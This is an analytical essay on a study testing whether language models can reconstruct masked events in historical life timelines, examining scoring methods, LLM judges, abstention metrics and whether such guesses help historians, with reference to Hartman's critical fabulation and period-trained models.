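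Comparisons would suit a missing-event test meant only to rank models. A historian could read the hidden event beside two models' answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the closer one. The order of the answers should vary, since the competition's annotators chose the first story about 58 percent of the time. But one answer wins each comparison even when both are invented, so the results can't provide a hit rate.

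### Scoring the parts of an event

A single similarity score can't distinguish an answer with the wrong place from one with the wrong person. Separate labels for the people, action, place and date would show which of these is wrong. They would also reveal false details within a hit, which matter most to anyone studying confabulation. The table applies these labels to the invented answer "Vann starts night lessons for washerwomen in the schoolhouse, with Teale's help."

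| Part | Hidden event | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Opens an evening reading class | Starts night lessons | Agrees |
| People | Vann and laundry workers | Vann, washerwomen and Teale | Agrees, with one unsupported addition |
| Place | A church basement | The schoolhouse | Contradicts |
| Date | May 1878 | None given | Not stated |

This answer might count as a hit under the current rule, even though it gets the place wrong and includes an unsupported helper. Omitted details need their own label, "not stated", because leaving out a detail is different from inventing one. Scoring the date will usually reveal little because the prompt already provides it, but a researcher could leave it out of the prompt and then score it.

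The criteria must be concrete. Annotators in the SemEval competition also ticked which aspects of a story had influenced their choice, and their agreement was close to chance, at 0.05 for theme, 0.07 for the course of action and 0.11 for outcomes. They ticked theme for almost every question. People should find it easier to agree on a concrete question, such as whether a church basement is the same place as a schoolhouse.

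### Language models as judges

Human grading is slow, so researchers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers. The judge reads both texts together, whereas an embedding model converts each text to numbers separately before the comparison. In the SemEval competition, the best system that compared stories directly scored 78 percent, about the same as a single human annotator, while the best embedding-based system scored 72 percent.

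A language model judging free-text answers needs the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, measuring judges' agreement with a reliable checking program by Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether an answer was correct and 0.98 when it only had to compare the answer with the right one. A Qwen3 model with just 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 on the comparison task.

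Chandak and colleagues recommend the method for questions with only one right answer, however it is worded. "What did Vann do in May 1878?" has many right answers, so a judge can decide only whether an answer matches the recorded one.

The judge's instructions also affect the result. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), two people agreed on 95.7 percent of 235 answers, and the judge agreed with one of them on 90.2 percent and with the other on 86.0 percent. The judge was told to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one. In a missing-event test, the same rule could accept "Vann opens a bakery in a church basement" even if only one detail was right.

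A judge can be consistent without being right, since it could accept the same wrong answer every time. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded 300 answers about solar cells twice. It repeated 99.7 percent of its verdicts when it had the reference answer and 97.3 percent when it didn't.

A judge asked for separate scores may not be reliable on all of them. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with a human's on four criteria over 1,238 answers. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.83 on one criterion but 0.10 to 0.26 on the others. On one of those, the judge averaged 0.57 points and the human 0.05. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, but a researcher using a newer one should still check the judge's scores for each part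 of the event separately.

Automatic scorers can miss small factual changes. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) altered scientific answers by reversing a statement or replacing a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". Similarity measures such as BERTScore still scored some of the false versions above 0.85. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 when it judged answers one at a time to 0.53 when it saw the true and false versions side by side. GPT-4o had no reference answer, so its errors don't predict how well a judge would match an answer to a known event. A researcher could test this by changing one person, place or action in each hidden event and checking how many altered versions the scorer accepts.

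Using several judges makes the score depend less on any one of them. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) took the majority verdict of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. During its development, the researchers noticed that many models gave the same "wrong" answer to some questions, and that this answer was a valid synonym missing from the official list.

The same check could be useful for historical misses. If a dozen models independently wrote that Vann published an article in May 1878, a historian could search Teale's newspaper for it. The article might exist, or the answers might agree only because the models share assumptions about what a teacher with a friend in printing would do.

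## What the models scored and what a score shows

The 18 models in the results table of Sui and colleagues matched an average of 40.4 percent of masked events under the base prompt, without a hint. Only OpenAI's GPT-5-chat matched more than half. Sui and colleagues mention 19 models in the text but don't identify the extra one. All 18 in the table came out in 2024 or 2025, and GPT-5-chat and Qwen3-4B are the newest.

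Each model was tested on seven prompts, each with and without the event-type hint, which makes 14 settings. The last column gives each model's highest score in any setting.

| Model | Base prompt, no hint | Base prompt, with hint | Highest of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0% | 55.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (July 2025) | 47.1% | 50.2% | 53.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9% | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 46.5% | 56.8% |
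| Phi-4 | 44.2% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 46.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.6% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8% | 45.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 40.1% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.6% | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39.6% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 38.1% | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 37.1% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
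| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.8% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | 38.5% | 58.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 24.7% | 29.2% | 33.0% |

Only 21 of the 252 scores exceed 50 percent, and 12 of those are GPT-5-chat's. Thirteen models never reached 50 percent in any setting.

The highest scores overstate the performance a user could expect, because a user wouldn't know in advance which prompt would work best. OLMo-2-7B has the second-highest score in the study, 58.8 percent, but only with both the hint and the eccentric prompt. With neither, it scored 25 points lower and ranked 17th of 18. The hint alone raised its score by less than 5 points, so most of the difference came from the prompt. The same combination gave Qwen3-4B 56.8 percent but its July 2025 version only 42.0 percent.

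Larger models did better within the OLMo-2 family under the base prompt, but not within Qwen2.5, where the smallest model beat both larger ones.

Small differences between models mean little. Sui and colleagues don't give the total number of masked events, but one of their significance tests implies about 65,000 answers from the four OLMo-2 models. Dividing by four models and 14 settings gives roughly 1,150 events. With that many events, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and 13 of the 18 models scored between 37 and 45 percent under the base prompt without the hint.

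Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. The closest recent test is *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), in which 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters wrote missing passages of narratives. They averaged 3.80 out of 5 for quality, and the best scored 4.02. But these scores measure five aspects of storytelling, such as coherence, so a model can score well by inventing an event that fits the story. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 percent on Chronologic's hidden-text questions, which suggests that current models would beat the 2025 scores, although those questions use different material and scoring.

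### Easier and harder events

Accuracy, averaged with and without the hint, ranged from 44.8 percent for role events to 24.9 percent for cognitive ones. These figures appear to pool all the prompts, including the one for false answers, so they are slightly lower than the base-prompt scores.

Sui and colleagues suggest that cognitive events are hardest because a belief or opinion has little connection to anything observable in the neighbouring events. This is plausible, since the posts a teacher like Hester Vann could hold were more limited than the subjects she could have an opinion on. The scoring may add to the difference, because sentences about appointments tend to be similar whatever the post.

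Accuracy also fell over the course of a timeline, from 45.0 percent for events at the beginning to 38.1 percent in the middle and 33.7 percent at the end. The number of neighbouring events can't be the main reason, because middle events, which have clues on both sides, would then be the easiest to guess.

Memory is another possible explanation, because biographies on the web often cover how a career began. In support of it, Sui and colleagues point out that accuracy fell by 8.6 points from beginning to end in the audited OLMo-2 models and by 12.0 points in the others. But the OLMo-2 models started lower, so the relative declines are close. Their accuracy fell by 22 percent, from 39.9 to 31.3 percent, while the others' fell by 26 percent, from 46.4 to 34.4 percent.

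The extraction rules may also contribute. o3 put undated events last when the context didn't suggest a place for them, so some of the final events had no date as a clue.

The next table divides the masked events into quarters by word count, and the people into quarters by the number of events in their timelines.

| Quarter | Event length, no hint | Event length, with hint | Timeline length, no hint | Timeline length, with hint |
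|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 33.4% | 34.7% | 41.4% | 48.1% |
| Second | 36.1% | 39.9% | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| Third | 39.7% | 42.6% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Longest | 46.6% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 35.2% |

Without the hint, accuracy is 13 points higher for the longest events than for the shortest, a larger gap than GPT-5-chat's lead over the average model. Length here is that of the masked sentence, which is hidden from the model. Sui and colleagues' explanation that "longer local contexts aid reconstruction" therefore works only if long events tend to have long neighbours, and they don't report whether they do.

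The scoring is a more likely cause. A longer sentence has more room to repeat names, places and subjects from the rest of the timeline, which a model can copy without identifying the event, although the extra details should also make the sentence harder to match. Story-emb, trained on much longer texts, may also handle very short events poorly. If long descriptions of two different events from the same timeline passed the threshold more often than short ones, length would be inflating the scores.

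Timeline length has a less regular effect. Accuracy rose from the first quarter to the second, then fell. Sui and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of long contexts, but o3 had to keep each event to 30 words, so even 20 events make at most 600 words, far fewer than any of these models can read. A better explanation may be that long timelines contain finer details. When five events cover a life, the missing one may be a career change, whereas with 20 it may be one of several meetings in the same year.

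These breakdowns examine one factor at a time. Role events might be longer than cognitive ones or come earlier in a life, so three of the patterns might partly reflect the same effect. A single statistical model with all four factors could separate them, and it should also account for repeated questions about the same event. The test for event length found a correlation of only 0.09. Its p-value has more than 120 zeros after the decimal point because the test treated 65,000 answers as independent, although they concern about 1,150 events in 156 lives.

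### Events that most models missed

The models tended to fail on the same events. While 2.2 percent of events were matched by every model, 59.1 percent were missed by at least ten models and 38.5 percent by at least 15.

The 59.1 percent figure is not evidence of shared failure. If 19 models each missed 60 percent of events at random, about 81 percent of events would be missed by ten or more models. The other two figures do show clustering. At random, only 7 percent of events would be missed by 15 or more models, and practically no event would be a hit for all 19.

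Sui and colleagues also measured how much the misses of each pair of models overlapped, dividing the number of events that both missed by the number that at least one missed. The result was usually 0.6 to 0.7, compared with the roughly 0.43 expected if each model missed 60 percent of events at random.

They found no obvious reason for the shared misses in the archive's catalogue data and suggest studying the social and economic position of the people whose lives the models got wrong. That would be worth doing, but many of the events may be impossible to guess. If Vann sold her piano in 1881 to pay a doctor, clues about schools, newspapers and laundry workers would not lead a model or a historian to guess the sale. Historians could try to guess the events that at least 15 models missed, using the same clues. If they failed too, the cause would be the clues rather than the models. A few shared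 misses could also come from mistakes in the timelines.

Models that miss the same event can give different wrong answers, but research on multiple-choice tests suggests that they often give the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of results and 60 percent on another, roughly double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar tendency between OpenAI and Anthropic models, but on only 46 science questions, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes.

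If this carries over to free-text answers, several models agreeing on an unrecorded event would be only weak evidence that it happened.

### Testing for a memory advantage

If developers had trained the unaudited models on texts about these 156 people, those models should score higher than audited models of similar general ability. Sui and colleagues compared three audited OLMo-2 models with unaudited models that had similar results on general tests. A positive difference means OLMo-2 did better.

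| Audited model | Unaudited models | Average difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | −4.1 | −8.4 to 1.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | −0.9 to 3.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | −3.3 to 5.7 |

All three intervals include zero, so the average differences aren't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models are equal. To show equality, a researcher would first choose a difference too small to matter, such as 2 points, and then check that the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. None of these intervals falls within that range. The OLMo-2-13B comparison comes closest to excluding a memory advantage, because its interval allows an unaudited lead of at most 0.9 points, compared with 3.3 and 8.4 points for the other two.

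The result for Llama depends heavily on one prompt. Llama beat OLMo-2-7B in 12 of 14 settings (p = 0.013 by a sign test, which counts only wins and losses). OLMo-2-7B's two wins came with the eccentric prompt, by 11.5 and 21.4 points. Sui and colleagues left that prompt out of the other two comparisons because the Gemma 2 models couldn't handle it, but kept it in this one. Without it, Llama wins all 12 settings by an average of 7.5 points.

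The average p-value of 0.354 used to summarise the comparisons isn't a valid test, and it leaves out the sign tests.

Llama may lead because its training data included text about these people, but it may also follow the instructions better or write sentences that suit the scorer. The comparison can't support the claim that memory gave the unaudited models no advantage. It also leaves out GPT-5-chat, whose high score most needs an explanation.

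Other results suggest that stored knowledge matters little. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 8.6 percent. On the missing-event test, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, 43.3 percent to 42.6. If recall of obscure facts produced many of the hits, GPT-4o should have had a clear lead.

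A more direct check is to run each timeline twice, once with the person's real name and once with a made-up one. The other clues would stay the same, but the model would lose its best cue for recalling training data about that person. A lower score with the made-up name would suggest that the model had relied on memory. The made-up name should suggest the same sex and period as the real one, since a model can use those as clues too.

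### What lies behind a hit or a miss

The table below lists what could lie behind each result, using Vann's evening class of May 1878.

| Result | Possible reason | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Recall | The model has read a local history page about the class. | Search the training data, or change her name |
| Hit | Inference from neighbouring events | Laundry workers read aloud at a meeting the next year. | Remove the 1879 meeting from the timeline |
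| Hit | Generic guess | Teachers often taught evening classes. | Ask about a teacher who never taught one |
| Miss | False answer | Vann never wrote an article on pay. | Look for documents that rule it out |
| Miss | True but unrecorded answer | She wrote the article, but no document in the collection mentions it. | Search newspapers and other archives |

Only recall gives the model a source for its answer. Inference is harder to judge, because clues can make an event nearly certain or merely likely. If the timeline shows that a woman resigned as head of a school, she must have been appointed earlier, so a model that supplies the appointment has sound support. A generic guess has no support in the person's own life, so it is a confabulation even when it is right.

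The models' high accuracy on roles could come from recalling biographies, which list jobs, from neighbouring events, which often imply them, or from guessing, since people in the same line of work tend to hold the same jobs. The published scores don't show how many correct answers came from each.

Misses are also hard to interpret. GPT-5-chat missed 49 percent of events under the base prompt without the hint, but some of those answers may still be true. Most are probably false, since a specific event invented for a specific month is unlikely to have happened. Vaguer answers are more likely to be true. For example, "Vann attends church in Marlow Ferry" would be a fairly safe guess for May 1878, but a historian would learn almost nothing from it.

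The score can't measure how readily a model makes up events, because the prompt requires an answer. Sui and colleagues found that the models followed instructions in nearly every combination of model and prompt. GPT-5-chat matched twice as many events as OLMo-2-1B, but both presumably answered almost every time.

### Counting abstentions

An altered test could add one sentence to the prompt: "If the other events do not show what happened, say that you do not know." Suppose a model then gets 30 hits and 50 misses on 100 masked events, and abstains on the other 20. Its miss rate across all items is 50 percent, which measures how often a question leads to an unmatched claim. Its miss rate across the 80 claims it made is 62.5 percent, which measures how often a claim fails to match.

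Either could serve as a confabulation rate, provided that readers remember what it counts.

Suppose the same model also takes the original test, which requires an answer. It keeps its 30 hits and 50 misses and guesses on the 20 events where it had abstained, adding 5 hits and 15 misses. The table compares the two versions under several published scoring rules.

| Measure | Calculation | Abstention allowed | Answer required |
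|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ events | 30% | 35% |
| Misses among all events | misses ÷ events | 50% | 65% |
| Misses among assertions | misses ÷ (hits + misses) | 62.5% | 65% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | misses ÷ (misses + abstentions) | 71.4% | 100% |
| F-score (SimpleQA) | 2 × hits ÷ (events + assertions) | 33.3% | 35% |
| Net score, 1-point penalty | hits − misses | −20 | −30 |
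| Net score, 4-point penalty | hits − 4 × misses | −170 | −225 |

The version that guesses more scores higher on both the hit rate and the F-score. Wei and colleagues designed the F-score to combine the share of all questions that a model gets right, here 30 percent, with the share of its attempts that are right, here 37.5 percent. An extra guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so at 33.3 percent, a 17 percent chance is enough. Wei and colleagues recognise that the F-score can reward guessing and describe a fixed penalty for wrong answers as a way to avoid this.

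Running both versions would also test whether the model abstains on the events it is less likely to guess correctly. In this example it tended to, since 25 percent of its forced guesses were hits, compared with 37.5 percent of the answers it gave when it could abstain. If the two rates had been equal, its abstentions would have been no better than random.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model doesn't get fully right. Partly correct answers count in the denominator but not as wrong answers. A model that never abstains and gets no partial credit therefore scores 100 percent, however many questions it gets right. This measure would not distinguish GPT-5-chat from OLMo-2-1B on the original missing-event test.

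A single net score also has a weakness, because a model that abstained every time would get zero, which is higher than −20. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have ranked fourth among their 36. A report would be clearest if it gave the numbers of hits, misses and abstentions, so that readers could apply any penalty they liked.

Telling a model that it may abstain may not be enough to make it do so. The AA-Omniscience prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells models to say when they don't know an answer because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, still had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. It answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and about 49 percent wrongly.

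A vague instruction also leaves the confidence threshold for answering up to each model. The prompt could instead state a required confidence and a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Repeating the test at thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent would show whether the model answers more selectively as the penalty increases.

Results from newer models show why accuracy and restraint need separate scores. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8 percent. A model with little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate if it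 abstains often enough.

All these scoring rules still reward a lucky guess. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a stricter rule to commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. The test included 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, each asked three times. Any answer to these counted as a violation, even a correct one, because the system couldn't have found it in the documents.

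On 18 of the test's questions, Google's system answered 98.1 percent of the time, OpenAI's 22.2 percent and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7 percent. Across the whole test, the answers the systems gave were almost equally accurate, at 97 to 98 percent. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Eighteen questions are too few to show whether OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's rates really differ, but the gap between those rates and Google's is far too large to be chance.

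Their rule would count all 80 assertions in the example as violations. That is too harsh for a timeline, where neighbouring events sometimes establish what is missing. A researcher could instead add false gaps to the test, such as a placeholder in Vann's timeline for June 1881, a month for which neither the documents nor the other events suggest anything happened. The model should abstain there, and any event it supplied would be invented. The share of false gaps that a model filled would measure its tendency to invent events, without needing an embedding or a threshold.

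## Whether guessed events are of use to historians

A historian facing a gap in somebody's life may want a good guess even if nobody can confirm it. Sui and colleagues took this idea from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery. Her practice, critical fabulation, is much stricter than filling in a blank. She uses it to tell what an archive left out about the people silenced in it, within the limits of the evidence.

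### What critical fabulation allows

In 1792 an English court tried John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, for murdering two girls on board. The ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had flogged one of them for days. *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) is about the other girl, who was barely mentioned at the trial. A lawyer asked whether there had been a girl called Venus, and the surgeon said there had. The jury acquitted Kimber of both murders.

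Hartman had given Venus only two sentences in an earlier book because "I feared what I might invent, and it would have been a romance." In the essay she writes part of that romance. Venus "could have beheld her dying friend", and could have whispered to her and rocked her. The conditional verbs remind readers that no document records the scene. Hartman later switches to the plain past tense for a sailor who sees the girls together, but first she tells readers to "picture them".

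In *Saidiya Hartman in Conversation with Rhea Dillon*, Hartman discusses how she wrote about the murdered girl in the earlier book. By Hartman's count, the trial record has seven words about the girl. Hartman tried to tell the story "without filling in all of the gaps" and to "narrate and withhold at the same time", mostly by rearranging and expanding the fragments she had. She calls this discipline "narrative restraint", according to the encyclopedia article *Saidiya Hartman*.

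In critical fabulation, a writer may build on documents and imagine what might have happened, but may not present the imagined part as a finding or give the story an ending the evidence can't support. Hartman also feels an obligation to the dead. Much of what survives about girls like Venus comes from people who sold or abused them, and she wants to tell their stories without repeating the abuse.

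The missing-event test requires an exact answer, which discourages hedges such as "could have". The eccentric prompt even tells the model to begin its private reasoning with "I have successfully reconstructed the missing event."

The test also could not score Hartman's scene, because nobody knows whether Venus comforted her friend. Whether or not it happened, the scene makes readers notice what the trial left out.

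### The case for letting a model guess

Sui and colleagues argue that because records are unequal, historians who write only what documents establish will keep writing mostly about people who left documents. Critical fabulation is one way to avoid this, but it is slow because the writer has to read a great deal of material closely to keep the story consistent with it. A language model could read far more of an archive and propose several events that fit. The group prefers several candidates because readers could mistake a single answer for the truth.

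Models already fill gaps in damaged ancient inscriptions, and some also hope to use them to fill gaps in the records of people's lives. Ten undocumented years in a woman's life limit a guess far less than a damaged inscription does, because a broken stone usually shows where letters are missing and roughly how many there were, and inscriptions often repeat set phrases.

The strongest argument for such guesses is that they can help a historian decide where to look. If a model guesses that Hester Vann, the invented teacher, opened an evening class in May 1878, a historian could check the church's accounts for it. A one-in-ten chance of success may justify a search that takes an afternoon. By that standard, the best model, which matched about half of the masked events, looks promising.

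However, the study didn't test lists of candidates. Each model gave one sentence per question, even under a prompt that told it to answer "as diversely and creatively as you can". A list would score higher simply for being longer. Five independent guesses, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, would include at least one correct one 41 percent of the time. A fair test would compare a model's five candidates with five stock events, such as a marriage, a move or a new job.

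The group also leaves for later work the search for gaps that nobody has noticed, which they call "unknown unknowns". Their current test covers "known unknowns". To test for unnoticed gaps, a researcher could delete an event's whole line, including the date, and ask the model whether anything is missing. The researcher could also mix in some unaltered timelines to count false alarms.

Every timeline leaves out most of a life, so a model that reported a gap between each event and the next would nearly always be right but wouldn't help historians. Before such reports could be useful, someone would have to decide which omissions matter.

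### From hidden events to lost ones

The test supports the case for guessing only if models guess lost events about as well as masked ones. The work of the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, whom Sui and colleagues cite on "archival silence", gives good reason to doubt this. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide in retrospect what was important. Every masked event escaped silence at the first two points, because somebody wrote it down and somebody kept the document, but many lost events were never written down.

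Suppose documents record 5 percent of the notable events in Vann's life, and a model matches 40 percent of those. Its success rate across all events could be anywhere from 2 percent, if it got none of the unrecorded ones right, to 97 percent, if it got them all right. Testing more recorded events would make the 40 percent more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

Neither extreme is likely, and the direction of the error is hard to tell. Lost events may be easier to guess than recorded ones, since people seldom write down what is routine. They may also be harder, because the people who kept the records had their own reasons for keeping them. Hartman finds women like Venus in ledgers, a legal indictment and the journal of an overseer who raped the women he controlled. A model that continued a timeline built from such sources might well add another sale or punishment, but it would be less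 likely to suggest a friendship, because friendships rarely appear in them.

The average score also doesn't show how much results varied between people. For a fifth of the 156 people, every model missed at least half of the events. If those people had the most unusual lives, models will be least useful for the people historians most need help with.

Sand (2026), a historian of Japan, describes an accidental test of this problem in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*. It involves a diary he teaches, written by a 16-year-old schoolgirl he calls Setsuko S. Her family printed it privately in 2019, and his translation is not online. In August 1944 she read a newspaper report about Japanese civilians who had killed themselves on Saipan, and wrote that she hoped to be "no weaker" than the women who died there. She was in the Japanese countryside at the time and never went to Saipan.

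Sand asked three chatbots what the diary said about the island. Gemini described the diarist as a typist on Saipan who went from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". It also gave her diary an opening line that Sand traced to an unidentified soldier's diary. ChatGPT supplied false quotations. Only DeepSeek replied that it knew of no verifiable source.

Gemini's version got her location wrong and also replaced a patriotic girl's opinion with the disillusionment a modern reader might expect. Sand argues that chatbots flatten the past in this way because they rely on the most popular sources. Most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so the chatbots put her in it. An article excerpted by the website Bunk gives an older example, in which GPT-4 filled a fur trader's diary with melancholy thoughts about the wilderness, though real traders didn't write like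 that.

Sand asked about only one diary and is wary of generalising from it. He suspects that invention is fundamental to the design of chatbots, but DeepSeek's answer suggests that they can avoid it. His question gave the models only a name, a diary and a place, whereas a timeline offers several real events as clues. Still, historians can check a guess this way only where a record survives. Sand discovered the error only because he had the diary, just as Waddington could check what Goebbels had written.

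A better test would use events that are actually missing from the known records. When an archive acquires a box of unread letters, researchers could build timelines from the existing records, collect the models' guesses, and then open the box. Surviving letters are still a selective sample, but this test would be closer to the historian's situation than hiding an event that is already known.

### Models that have read only old texts

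Another approach is to exclude modern sources from the training data. For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. They argue that the model must fill gaps with the ideas of the period because it had no later text to learn from, and that its hallucinations therefore offer a view of how people then made sense of things.

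When researchers prompted a language model with the word "computer", it wrote about an enlarged right lung "infiltrated with pus". They explain this as a chain of associations from computing to statistics, then to records of death and disease, and finally to lungs.

That explanation is ingenious, but the researchers worked it out after seeing the answer. About 7 percent of the documents were medical, so a small model given an unfamiliar prompt may simply have drifted into medical prose. The model also missed the Victorian meaning of "computer", a person who did calculations. The researchers could test their explanation by running "computer" and a set of made-up words many times each, then counting how often lungs appear.

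The training texts are also narrow. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that working-class and colonised people are underrepresented. They warn that the model is not "a proxy for Victorian consciousness". It may help scholars study how published writers connected ideas such as progress and empire, but it can't supply the views of people those writers ignored.

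Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, make a similar criticism of talkie, a chatbot trained on English texts from before 1931. Its developers chose that date largely to avoid copyright problems, and relied on printed material that was easy to obtain. In one exchange, talkie said it would not let a Black professor teach its child. The critics argue that a casual user could take such an answer as the view of everyone in 1930. They add that absence from the record is itself evidence, which takes expertise to interpret, and that a chatbot that always has an answer hides this absence.

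The two groups seem to disagree about filters. Polay and colleagues fault talkie's developers for doing so little to shield users from bigoted answers. Grigorian and Yaghoobian think that removing prejudice from a historical model falsifies the record, though they also say that such models need not be widely deployed as chatbots. Scholars studying racism need the unfiltered output, but members of the public who see it need to know whose opinions it reflects.

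### Plausible invention without the status of evidence

Archaeologists face the same question when they simulate past societies. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026) had models play a warrior and a blacksmith in a hillfort in north-west Iberia in the first century BC. The warrior wants his repaired sword but can't pay the full price. In one run he blamed his lack of coins on the Atuatuci, a real tribe that Julius Caesar described, though the prompts hadn't mentioned them.

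The researchers used to call such additions "coherent hallucination" or "principled gap-filling", but now prefer "plausible narrative expansion". They insist that an invented line is not evidence, even if it names a documented tribe.

The researchers' own example supports this rule more strongly than they point out. Caesar's Atuatuci lived in what is now Belgium, more than 1,000 kilometres from the hillfort, so a blacksmith in Iberia had little reason to worry about them. The detail still passed the study's check for anachronism because it belonged to the right period. The researchers recommend that archaeologists and historians review such details in future.

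In the missing-event test, too, a guess can suggest a question or help a class imagine a situation without anyone citing it as fact. The term "principled gap-filling" would obscure the difference between a guess and a fact, because it makes invention sound like a method of discovery.

### Searching before guessing

A guess is needed only when a search has failed, and AI agents have made searching much faster. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) asked OpenAI's model who drew an anonymous sketchbook, owned by Yale University, of a journey from Montreal to Fort William in 1808. He had spent many hours on the question without success. The model named an artist from public sources in 22 minutes. It also identified a little-known source in a paper archive and correctly predicted that this source would prove its answer.

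Humphries thought a person would be unlikely to repeat the feat, but later reported in *The Implications of Fast History* (2026) that the curator Abe Zettek and his colleague Shawn Patterson had also identified the artist as Chabot, two years before the model did. They were preparing a museum exhibit and had not put their findings online. Their agreement makes the model's result more convincing, because they reached the answer independently and the model had probably not read their work.

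This case also began with a guess by the model, but the output included where to find the proof. Once someone had examined the source, the model's confident wording no longer mattered.

This is one success on a problem that Humphries chose, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. Other reports are similar. In *The sheer volume of untapped knowledge sitting in public archives is staggering*, Belshaw (2026) describes a software architect who used AI to find unknown information in the archives of the Dutch East India Company within hours. Agents could be especially useful for researching obscure people, who may appear in a single line on each of several thousand pages, though they can't find information that was never recorded.

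The best use of a model therefore depends on what has happened to the evidence, as these invented examples show.

| State of the evidence | Example from Vann's life | Best use of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Online | A digitised newspaper reports her evening class. | Find the report and cite it |
| On paper only | A church's account books may mention the class. | Suggest which books to read |
| Lost, but other records offer clues | Three laundry workers could read by 1879. | Propose several explanations and give reasons |
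| Never recorded | Vann had private thoughts as she watched them read. | Say that they are unknown |

The missing-event test most closely resembles the third row. As agents search more archives, some of those gaps will turn out to belong in the first two rows.

### Labels, sources, alternatives and consent

Sui and colleagues leave ethical safeguards and the tracking of sources to future work. The simplest safeguard is to label invented text, because readers can't reliably recognise it by its style. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two literary scholars ten real Victorian passages and ten that their model had written. The scholars judged real passages to be machine-made nine times out of 20. One scholar recognised every generated passage, but the other accepted four as genuine. Two readers are too few to give a reliable error rate, though both were specialists.

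Polay and colleagues object to talkie's current label, which calls some answers "potentially inappropriate" and lets users reveal them with a click. They would prefer a warning that the content is probably incomplete and, at best, a narrow view of the past. A notice on a website can also get lost when somebody copies the text. Hartman's "could have" is more likely to survive copying because it is part of the sentence. Without such wording, a guess about Vann could end up on a local history page and then in the training data of a later model, which might repeat it as fact.

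A historian could judge the guess if it came with provenance, a record of where each detail comes from. A useful answer might name the recorded events behind the guess: "Vann may have taught laundry workers to read in 1878. She was a teacher, and three laundry workers read aloud at a meeting in 1879. No document mentions a class." If the answer also placed the class in a church basement, a reader could see that this detail was invented.

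An institution can also provide only real documents. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Living Library* (2026) describes a system that answers plain-language questions with items from the archive. A talking avatar of Roosevelt is optional. According to the library's summary, the main risk is attributing invented words to a real person, and the project has not resolved it.

Offering several alternatives helps only if they differ in substance, whereas an evening class, a night school and a reading group are versions of the same guess. The list should also include the possibility that nothing notable happened and, for each candidate, the kind of record that would support it.

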